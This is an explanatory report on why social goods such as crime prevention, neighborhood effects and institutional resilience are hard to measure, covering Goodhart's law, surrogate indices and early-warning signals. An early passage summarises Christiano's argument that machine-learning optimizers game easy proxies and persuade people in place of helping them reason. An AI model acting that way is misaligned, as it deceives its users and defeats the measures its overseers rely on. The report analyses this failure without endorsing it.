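# Why some social goods are hard to measure: delay, diffuseness, counterfactuality and contestedness

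## What it means to measure a social good

A social good is something valuable to a society as a whole or to people's lives in it. Examples include honest courts, a public that understands what it votes on, and the trust between strangers that lets someone leave a bicycle unlocked outside a shop. Governments, companies and charities track such goods with numbers like survey answers, test scores and crime counts. These numbers measure some goods well. For others, they arrive late, miss most of the effect or rest on assumptions that reasonable people reject. Scholars have argued since the nineteenth century about how much of this problem better methods could solve.

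In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are hard to measure. For example, he contrasts reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime, and persuading someone with helping them work out what is true. He also contrasts reducing a feeling of uncertainty with increasing knowledge, raising reported life satisfaction with helping someone live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper with increasing real control over resources.

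Reducing crime and reducing reported crime mostly call for the same actions under weak optimization, since a police force that wants fewer reports will probably begin by trying to stop crimes. The two goals diverge under strong optimization, which means searching widely for the actions that score highest on a stated measure, because a wide search turns up actions that nobody had in mind. For example, American victims reported about 40 percent of simple assaults to the police in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. If police stations made reporting so tiresome that the share fell to 30 percent, reported simple assaults would drop by a quarter even though just as many took place.

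Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. That works for getting Bob to vote for Alice, but not for helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick score to learn from. Christiano also predicts that repairs to the measures will eventually fail. Other writers dispute this, but his pairs of examples are useful whether or not he is right. In this report, "drift" means the growing gap between what optimization delivers and the good that people wanted from it.

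Washington, D.C. recently had a dispute over this pair. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation* (2026), a Republican staff report of December 2025 found that the city's former police chief had pressed commanders to manipulate crime statistics. The committee's Democrats replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) that crime really had fallen since 2023. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) found that around 2013 the police had closed the independent unit that checked whether each offense classification matched the written report. It also found that authorized users could change a classification after approval without alerting the officer who wrote the report, and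 some staff described supervisors steering classifications toward the trend the supervisors wanted.

The inspectors did not test whether individual reports were accurate. Newsday (2026) reported that the U.S. attorney's office found a significant number of misclassified reports, but that neither it nor the House committee found grounds to charge anyone. Crime may have fallen, and misclassification may also have lowered the recorded figures. The published figures alone cannot separate the two effects because, as Laurel Eckhouse explains in a study of police metrics, theory predicts manipulation but researchers see only the altered data.

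### The basic terms

An indicator is an observable quantity that stands for a good, as the number of books a library lends stands for how much a town reads. It becomes a proxy when people or machines are rewarded for improving it instead of the good itself, as when the council ties the library's budget to the number of loans. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its link to the good once it becomes a target. If automatic renewals count as loans, for example, the librarians may use them to raise the count without anyone reading more, which makes the count a poorer guide to reading than it was before the budget depended on it.

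An indicator can also be bad when nobody is gaming it, because it may lack reliability or construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms three times in a row is reliable, even if the person on it weighs 67. Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator captures the concept it is meant to measure. An arithmetic test made of long word problems is partly a reading test, so a child who is still learning the language may score badly despite being good at arithmetic.

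Indicators describe how things stand, but most decisions also require knowing what caused what. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign a treatment at random. For example, a gardener with forty tomato plants can toss a coin for each plant to decide whether it gets fertilizer. Without the coin, the gardener might favor the plants in the sun and then mistake the effect of the sunshine for that of the fertilizer. The treatment effect is the difference that a treatment makes to an outcome. If the fertilized plants yield 3.0 kilograms on average and the rest yield 2.4, the estimated effect is 0.6 kilograms per plant.

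### Four sources of difficulty

Some results of a policy appear years after officials have to decide whether to continue it (delay). Some effects are spread over so many people that each person's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation (diffuseness). Some goods are valuable for what they prevent, so measuring them means comparing what happened with what would have happened had someone acted differently (counterfactuality). And some goods can't be measured until someone takes a side in a dispute about values (contestedness).

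Two complications can add to any of these difficulties. First, people respond to being measured. Drivers slow down for a speed camera, so it records lower speeds than those around the next bend. Second, the thing people are measuring can change the standard by which they judge it. After a few years, the regulars at a restaurant that salts everything heavily will find other food bland and give the restaurant excellent reviews.

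It matters which of these difficulties better tools would remove. A difficulty is practical if more data, skill or computing would remove it, and built-in if it would remain for an observer who knew every fact about the past and present. This observer does not know the future and has no special authority over what people should value.

Unreported crime is an easy case because the difficulty of measuring it is practical. An observer who knew every past fact would know the full count. The Bureau of Justice Statistics already removes part of the difficulty with a survey that asks people what happened to them, whether or not they told the police. The survey's reports go back to 1973, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *BJS Releases Criminal Victimization, 2024*. The bureau estimated that victims reported 73 percent of robberies to the police in 2024, but 24 percent of rapes and sexual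 assaults, which means about three went unreported for every one reported.

Practical difficulties can still grow. Lohr (2025) points out in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that only about 49 percent of the people selected for the survey in 2024 responded, compared with close to 90 percent in 1993. The published confidence intervals do not account for any bias this nonresponse introduces. A smaller sample also made the intervals wider in 2024. Money and persistence would help with both problems.

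Even an observer who knew all the facts would need a definition of what to count. For 2025, the Washington police report 126 homicides and the FBI's system lists 116, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General considers each figure correct under its own rules. This is a minor problem, because the observer could publish both counts and explain the difference. Prevention is much harder to measure. The burglaries that a new patrol prevented never happened, and it is far from obvious that knowing everything that did happen would be enough to count them.

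### Optimists, skeptics and the thermometer

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, holds that everything that matters can be measured. In *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he defines measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction in uncertainty based on observation". He argues that anything that matters has observable consequences, so someone who has seen that one couple is more in love than another must have observed some difference, and can describe it and start recording it. Hubbard rejects the objection that this captures only the correlates of love, since a bathroom scale registers only the deformation of a spring and people still accept that it measures weight. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that a theory connects the spring to the weight, while nothing similar connects the correlates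 to love. Hubbard replied that physicists predict orbits very well without a unified understanding of gravity.

Many goods go unmeasured out of habit. Hubbard calls one such habit "measurement inversion", which Analytics (2014) explains as managers' tendency not to measure the things they know least about. But Hubbard's definition sets a low bar. Police reports count as a measurement of crime because they reduce uncertainty about it, and they may be good enough for a resident deciding where to live. They are much worse as a target for a powerful optimizer, which will look for actions that change the reports without changing crime. Hubbard's standard suits people who use an indicator to make a decision, but it doesn't guarantee that the indicator will stay reliable once it becomes a target.

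The optimists' best precedent is temperature, whose history the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard. Even after people agreed on the freezing and boiling points of water, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between those points. The NYU notes report that when a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To choose among them, one has to know which liquid expands evenly as it warms, and finding that out takes a thermometer one already trusts.

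The boiling point itself varied. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. In the nineteenth century Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing thermometers for consistency rather than trying to prove any of them right. He varied the construction of each type and checked whether thermometers of that type still agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. Air was the better choice, and thermodynamic theory later explained why. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results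 of inquiry to correct it.

Optimists conclude that the lack of an agreed scale for trust or wellbeing today doesn't prove there will never be one. Skeptics reply that the thermometer makers had a stable quantity to find, and that social concepts may not have one. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, traces this "quantity objection" to nineteenth-century critics of Gustav Fechner, who was trying to measure the intensity of sensations. One of them, Johannes von Kries, thought it made no sense to say that one pain is exactly ten times as strong as another. If he was right, better instruments will not help, because an attribute such as pain can be stronger or weaker without being a quantity.

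The psychologist Joel Michell has revived the objection, using a scale of independence in old age. The scale lists twelve abilities that people tend to lose in order, from climbing stairs to bowel control. Someone who can do everything a neighbor can do and one thing more is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe alone are different kinds of loss, and Michell denies that either is larger than the other or that they are equal. If he is right, the difficulty is built into independence itself, because even an observer who knew exactly what every old person could do would have no sizes of loss to compare.

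Larroulet Philippi does not think this settles the matter. Many designers of psychological tests postulate that independence is an underlying quantity and treat the listed abilities as signs of it, much as seismologists came to do with earthquakes. The older earthquake scales combined panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground. In 1935 Charles Richter postulated that a single magnitude underlay how far one kind of seismometer swung. The idea could have failed, because it required instruments in different places to give the same magnitude for the same earthquake after a correction for distance. The first results were rough and held only for Southern California, and later research corrected them.

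Few social measures have faced a test like that. Larroulet Philippi grants that most human sciences lack the detailed quantitative theories that would make one possible, and cites methodologists who complain that researchers adopt ready-made scales with hardly any theory behind them. Until the human sciences develop such theories, the history of temperature measurement is a good reason to keep trying, but it gives little reason to expect success.

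Larroulet Philippi raises a further problem with Michell's scale. Suppose one woman can no longer climb stairs but bathes alone, while her neighbor can climb stairs but needs help in the bath. Neither can do everything the other can, so on Michell's account there is no fact about which of them is more independent. A researcher can still rank them by weighting the two abilities, but the weights amount to an opinion about which ability matters more, and the two women may not share it.

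## Delay: goods whose results come years later

Delay is the gap between an action and the outcome that would show whether it worked. A city that opens a preschool hopes, among other things, that its pupils will grow into adults who can support themselves. If the pupils are four years old, nobody can observe what they earn at thirty for another twenty-six years, even with more resources for measurement.

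Slow data collection is a separate, practical problem. If a statistics office takes eighteen months to publish last year's wages, employers have already paid those wages, and the office could publish sooner with more staff or better software. Delay seems inherent, because even complete knowledge of the present would not include what the preschoolers will earn. How much of it is inherent depends on how well people can predict late results from early ones. For some goods the first visible sign of decline is a collapse, but most show earlier signs, and officials have to decide how far to trust them.

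### The Moving to Opportunity experiment

Between 1994 and 1998 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 low-income families in an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. All had children and lived in public or subsidized housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles or New York. A lottery gave some families a rent voucher that for the first year they could use only in neighborhoods with a poverty rate below 10 percent, along with help finding a home there. It gave others an ordinary voucher with no such restriction. A control group received no voucher and could stay in public housing.

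Researchers soon found that moving to a better neighborhood improved adults' mental and physical health and made families safer. But the final official evaluation, which used earnings records from 2008 and a survey from 2008 and 2009, found no effect on the incomes of the adults or the children.

In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) used tax records through 2012 to follow up the same families, and grouped the children by their age at the lottery. Those under 13 were eight years old on average at that time. In their mid-twenties, the ones whose families had won a restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more than the control group. Only 48 percent of their families had used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children who moved was about twice as large, at $3,477 a year, or 31 percent of the control group's average. For children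 aged 13 to 18 at the lottery, the voucher appeared to lower earnings by $967, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving disrupts a child's friendships, and that only younger children then spend enough years in the new neighborhood to make up for it.

To find out why earlier researchers had missed the gain, Chetty and colleagues repeated their analysis with the data available in 2008. Only a few of the younger children had reached 24 by then, which left 552 earnings records. The estimated gain was $1,841, slightly more than the later figure, but so uncertain that it could easily have been due to chance. Adding the older children enlarged the sample but changed the estimate to a loss of $237, because the teenagers' results canceled out the younger children's. Earnings between the ages of 16 and 21 didn't show the gain either, because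 it appeared only after people had finished their education and started work. The earlier evaluators could have separated the age groups, but they would still have had too few adult earnings records for the younger children, since a child who was six in 1997 was only seventeen in 2008.

The results for young boys changed direction twice, so an evaluator's judgment of the program would have depended on the year. One to three and a half years after the lottery, boys in the restricted-voucher group had fewer behavior problems than those in the control group. As teenagers, they did somewhat worse at school and took risks somewhat more often. In their twenties, they earned an estimated $1,679 a year more than the control group, about the same gain as the girls.

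Splitting a sample into subgroups after a disappointing result is a common way to find false effects, since one subgroup will often look impressive by chance. Chetty and colleagues address this concern well. They had already predicted the age pattern from a separate study of more than five million families. They also randomly reassigned the vouchers 5,000 times in a computer simulation, and fewer than 1 percent of these reassignments produced a subgroup with results as strong across five outcomes.

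The new figures also depend on a forecast. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving at a young age raises lifetime earnings by about $302,000, but this assumes that the 31 percent gain, which they had observed only in people's twenties, will last a whole career. If it does, a family with two young children would pay about $22,400 more in federal tax, in present value, compared with $3,783 for the counseling that helped the family move. Officials who trusted the 2008 results would have rejected a program that probably costs the government less than public housing.

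### Surrogates and the surrogate index

Few officials can wait twenty years, so researchers look for a surrogate, an early outcome that predicts a later one. Cancer researchers use the size of a tumor to predict survival, and education researchers use test scores to predict earnings.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a criterion for when a surrogate can stand in for the later outcome. Once we know someone's surrogate, knowing whether they received the treatment must not help us predict the outcome. Suppose a school cuts its class sizes and uses test scores as a surrogate for adult earnings. Prentice's criterion requires that two pupils with the same score and background have the same expected earnings, whatever the size of their classes. If small classes also teach children to get along with each other, and employers pay for that, test scores don't meet the criterion, even if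 they predict earnings very well.

A single surrogate rarely captures everything a program does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method needs an experiment whose late outcomes are not yet known, and older records that contain both early and late outcomes for other people.

1. Use the older records to estimate the average late outcome for people with given early outcomes and a given background. This estimate is the surrogate index. In symbols, index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], where *Y* is the late outcome, *S* the early outcomes, *X* the person's background before the program, and E the average.
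2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment from their own early outcomes and background.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's average. The difference is the forecast of the long-run effect.

The forecast is correct on average under three assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that the treated and control groups are alike apart from the treatment once researchers have adjusted for background. Random assignment satisfies this assumption. The second is surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion. The third is comparability, which means that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in the older records as in the experiment. Comparability is a strong assumption when the delay is long. To learn how a job at twenty affects earnings at fifty, researchers need records of people who were twenty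 at least thirty years ago.

Suppose a program raises early employment by 10 percentage points, and past data link each point to 200 dollars of later yearly earnings. The forecast gain is 10 × 200 = 2,000 dollars a year. But suppose the program also persuades people to drop out of training courses, which lowers later earnings by 500 dollars a year. This loss doesn't depend on whether people find work early, so a forecast that uses early employment as the surrogate omits it. The true effect is 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 dollars a year.

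Researchers could not detect the missing 500 dollars from the two sets of data. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions cannot be tested until someone observes the late outcomes of people in the experiment. If the harm were 2,500 dollars instead of 500, the program would make people 500 dollars a year poorer, but the forecast would still be a gain of 2,000.

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the paradox can also arise when something hidden affects both the early and the late outcome. Motivation, for example, may help people find work sooner and separately raise their later earnings. Early employment would then appear to raise earnings more than it does in the past data, and 200 dollars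 a point would be too high.

### A test on a job-training program

Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a program that California introduced in the 1980s to help welfare recipients find work. Its randomized trial in Riverside County had 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from those of the first few quarters. They used records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment relates to later employment.

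| Quarters of early data | Forecast if the early effect simply continues | Forecast from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters the index was very close to the true figure of 6.4, while assuming that the early effect would continue gave almost twice that. The Riverside program pushed people to take any job they could find, and much of its effect faded. The index reflected that fading because it used records from the other counties.

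The result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The index used early employment, earnings and welfare receipt to predict average employment over nine years, and that average included the six early quarters. A researcher in 1990 would also not have known that six quarters were enough, and after two quarters the index gave only half the true effect. The comparability assumption also failed a direct check, because people in Riverside worked slightly less in later years than people elsewhere with the same early records, though the error happened to be small. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption and kept the other two, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. They propose building a public library of surrogates that have already predicted the long-run effects of similar programs.

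Moving to Opportunity shows that the problem is much harder when the early and late outcomes differ in kind. College attendance is an obvious surrogate for a child's later earnings, but most of the program's benefit did not come through college attendance. Chetty and colleagues projected earnings at 31 for the young children in the restricted-voucher group, based only on which colleges they attended, if any. The vouchers raised projected earnings by $687, less than half of the $1,624 gain that the same group already had in its mid-twenties. A surrogate based on the boys' behavior as teenagers would probably have predicted a loss.

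Companies face a similar but shorter delay when they test changes to their products. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that some multiply the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor. This can lead to poor decisions when the company then chooses its actions by that metric. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index matched the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month, but choosing whom to target by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

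Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement as a surrogate for purchases. In past data, the advertisements were informative and people who clicked often went on to buy. If the company then searches for the advertisement that gets the most clicks, it may end up with clickbait that sells nothing, an example of Goodhart's law. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

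### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from medicine. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, leaving many survivors with extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these worried doctors because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Patients with extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats before anyone had shown that the drugs prevented deaths.

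The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was supposed to show this. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and kept those who responded. Everyone in the main comparison therefore had extra beats that the drugs could suppress. The researchers then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

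After an average of ten months, 63 of the patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of those on the placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch. About two-thirds of the deaths were due to arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 but went on testing a third, moricizine. They ended that part early as well, in 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* says they stopped because too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and there was little chance that it would help anyone in the long run.

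Extra beats did correlate with sudden death, and the doctors had a sensible explanation for the link. But a badly damaged heart may cause both, in which case suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. The drugs must also have harmed patients in some way that didn't show up as extra beats. A surrogate index built from the records of untreated patients would have predicted that the drugs saved lives.

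Doctors may since have made the opposite mistake with the same trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly applied its result, which came from people who had recently had a heart attack, to people with quite different heart conditions. This is another comparability problem, because a result in one group of patients may not hold in another.

The trial exposed the bad surrogate within about two years because its patients were at high risk of dying soon. An equally bad surrogate for a school reform's effect on adult life could guide policy for a generation. Policymakers optimizing for it would also have far longer to drift away from what improves adult life before anyone noticed.

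### How well AI systems forecast

Besides using surrogates, researchers can predict a late outcome by asking a good forecaster, and in 2026 some of the best forecasters are AI systems. The usual human standard for comparison is superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often concern one-off events.

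Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and was comparing new AI systems with an old baseline. A live contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus largely answers this objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. The best human forecasters may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

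These forecasting contests cover short periods. AI systems join the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after their developers submit them, and a preliminary ranking after about ten days. The Metaculus Cup that began in August 2026 ends on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). AI systems have matched skilled people at forecasting events weeks or months ahead, but we can infer little from these results about how well either would forecast events thirty years ahead.

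Judging a policy also takes a harder kind of forecast, such as how crime will change if a city cuts its police budget, compared with if it does not. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such "if" questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. Even a good answer may not identify a cause. For example, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad for reasons unrelated to the result. To study this, the institute's researchers are using a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows.

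Developers can't train an AI system on distant forecasts the way they train it on near ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning behind forecasts that score well. This requires many questions with known answers. No one can score a forecast of what today's preschoolers will earn in 2052 until that year, and by then the system will be long obsolete.

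Testing a model on old questions can partly substitute for waiting to see whether its forecasts come true. A developer could ask a model in 2026 to forecast the years since 1996, but the model has probably read about what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of AI superiority that rest on questions with known answers, because the answers tend to leak into the test. Training a model only on text written before 1996 would reduce the leakage, but the test would still cover how 1996 led to 2026, which may be a poor guide to how 2026 will lead to 2056.

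Human forecasters have the same problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some superforecasters and others subject experts, about long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 near-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025, and reports that the two groups did about equally well. Nobody yet knows which group is better at the long-term questions, which were the reason for the tournament.

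### Which part of delay prediction can remove

By the time the program ends, the people it will make poorer have already dropped out of their courses. Someone who measured their qualifications as well as their employment could have included in the forecast the 500-dollar loss that the surrogate missed. Any effect a program will have on people's lives in thirty years must work through something that exists now, such as a skill, a habit, a friendship or an illness, so a complete description of the present would satisfy Prentice's criterion. Missing paths are a practical difficulty, and AI systems that can combine thousands of early signs should reduce it.

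Comparability over time is harder to achieve, because a forecaster also has to know what today's skills and habits will lead to. That evidence can only come from people who have already lived through the decades in question, in an economy that may have changed since. When conditions change quickly, good forecasters of every kind can be wrong at the same time. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year.

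Better prediction can therefore spare officials most of the wait when a program resembles earlier ones and conditions have changed little. Another job-training program in California might need six quarters of data instead of nine years. Prediction can also narrow the range of likely results for a new kind of preschool whose pupils will start work in the 2040s, but those results will partly depend on events that have not happened yet.

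## Sudden collapse after a hidden decline

Forecasting from early outcomes works only if the early outcomes change. Some goods look steady for years and then fail within weeks. For example, a volunteer ambulance service may answer its calls on time while fewer and fewer people in town are willing to cover a missed shift. At first, the service replaces a sick driver within a day. A few years later it takes a week, and eventually a month. Response times stay normal until two drivers fall ill together. The service has been losing resilience, the ability to recover from a shock, but its average response time doesn't measure that.

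Researchers who study lakes, coral reefs and the climate have tried to measure resilience directly. They worry about tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system shifts abruptly into a different state that may be hard to reverse. A lake that slowly takes in fertilizer from nearby farms can stay clear for a long time and then turn green with algae.

### Critical slowing down

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged. If the bowl slowly flattens, the ball still rests in the same place but takes longer to return after each nudge, and once the bowl is flat it doesn't return at all. Someone who recorded only the ball's resting place would see no change until the ball failed to return. Scientists call the slower return critical slowing down. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained how it could warn of an approaching tipping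 point.

Nobody can nudge a society and time its return, but small shocks arrive constantly and leave traces in ordinary readings. Let *y* be the distance of a reading from its usual level. A simple model of the next reading is

*y*(next) = *r* × *y*(now) + *e*,

where *e* is a new random shock with variance *s*², and *r* is the share of the old deviation that remains. In this model *r* is also the correlation between successive readings. As Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, explain, *r* approaches 1 as the system nears a tipping point, because the force pulling it back fades to nothing. Each reading then closely resembles the last.

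The variance grows too. Call it *V*. The new shock is unrelated to the old deviation, so their variances add up, which gives *V* = *r*²*V* + *s*². Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *s*² / (1 − *r*²).

If *r* is 0.5, the variance is *s*²/0.75, or 1.33 times *s*². If *r* rises to 0.9, the variance is *s*²/0.19, or 5.26 times *s*². The shocks are no bigger, but the variance almost quadruples because their effects last longer and add together. A shock loses half its effect by the next reading when *r* is 0.5, but takes nearly seven readings to do so when *r* is 0.9. The average reading is the same in both cases, so an official who watches only the average will miss the decline.

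Some historical evidence supports the theory. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) cites research that found rising correlation before eight well-known climate shifts in the distant past.

### False alarms and missed collapses

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares a weakness in this kind of evidence to a mistake in a criminal trial. A California prosecutor had argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description of the culprit. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968 because, in a city of millions, more than one person might match. Researchers can make a similar mistake if they study only systems that collapsed. They learn how often a signal comes before a collapse, but officials need to know how likely a collapse is once a signal appears.

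Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population under constant conditions, so there was no hidden decline to detect. The population's size fluctuated around a stable level, but if it fell below a threshold, the animals tended to die out. In 266 runs, the population collapsed by chance. The researchers examined the readings just before each collapse, as someone studying past disasters would. Many of these records had a significantly stronger upward trend in variance, or in the correlation between successive readings, than records from runs without a collapse. A streak of bad luck moves a population in the same direction several times in a row, which raises both the correlation and the variance.

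The two researchers also fitted an explicit model of an approaching tipping point to the 266 records. This method raised no false alarms, though they caution that the problem can still affect it. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large swing raises the variance, even if the system then recovers.

Even a good warning signal produces mostly false alarms when collapse is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 institutions will collapse this decade, and a signal appears in 8 of those 10 and in 99 of the other 990. Of the 107 institutions with the signal, only 8, or about 7 percent, will collapse. A fair test of a signal therefore has to include survivors. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) compared honey bee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived, and found no warning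 that a beekeeper could have acted on.

Other collapses happen without any slowing down. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that the theory applies only when pressure builds slowly and steadily, shocks are small and simple, and there are plenty of accurate readings. A large shock can push even a resilient system past its threshold, as a flood can close a well-run hospital. Rapid change can do the same if the system can't adjust in time. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which the range of safe conditions narrows while the pull back toward normal gets stronger, so variance and correlation fall before the shift instead of rising.

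Social indicators also tend to have short records. Suppose a country has twenty yearly democracy scores, and the true *r* rose from 0.5 in the first ten years to 0.9 in the last ten. An estimate of *r* from ten readings has a typical error of roughly √((1 − *r*²)/10), which is 0.27 for the first decade and 0.14 for the second. The error in the difference is about 0.31, so an observed rise of 0.4 could easily be chance. Longer records help, but *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) finds that reliable detection can be difficult even when a system meets the theory's assumptions exactly. Officials can catch more collapses by lowering the threshold for a warning, but they will also get more false alarms.

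### Granovetter's crowd

The threshold in a lake depends on chemistry and biology, but in a society it often depends on how people react to one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

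If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference no ordinary survey would detect. Yet Granovetter expects that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker.

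In general, if *p* is the share of the crowd now rioting, the share rioting at the next step is *F*(*p*), the share whose thresholds are at or below *p*. The riot stops growing when *F*(*p*) = *p*. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25, changing only their spread. As the standard deviation increased toward 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 just beyond 12.2.

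The second example does show slowing down if people can leave the riot as well as join it. After a small disturbance, the share of the deviation that remains at the next step equals the slope of *F*. That slope is about 0.2 when the standard deviation is 10, about 0.7 when it is 12, and 1 at the critical point. Someone who could watch a very large crowd absorb many small disturbances would therefore get a warning. Someone watching the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 would not, because there would be no earlier rioting to observe.

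Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city whose residents' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, about half would produce one rioter or none. Chance alone could therefore give two identical cities very different histories.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this unpredictability depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. They simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. When everyone obeyed their threshold, almost all members rioted in about a quarter of the groups but not in the rest. When people occasionally joined or left by mistake, nearly every group rioted within 25 steps, because someone eventually filled any gap in the thresholds. Groups of 1,000 did so within about 10 steps, while groups of 10 stayed hard to predict.

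This makes large crowds look more predictable, but only when many people are already close to joining. In a crowd with too few instigators, the same mistakes can start a riot that the thresholds alone would have prevented. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that such accidents may help explain the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

### Hidden preferences before the revolutions of 1989

In April 1989, months before the Berlin Wall fell, the economist Timur Kuran published a theory of why revolutions take people by surprise. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they admit to. Hiding an opinion compromises people's integrity to some degree, but open opposition is dangerous while few others have joined it. As the opposition appears to grow, joining becomes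 more attractive, and those who most dislike the government switch first. A government that most people hate can therefore look secure until a minor event persuades a few more to speak up.

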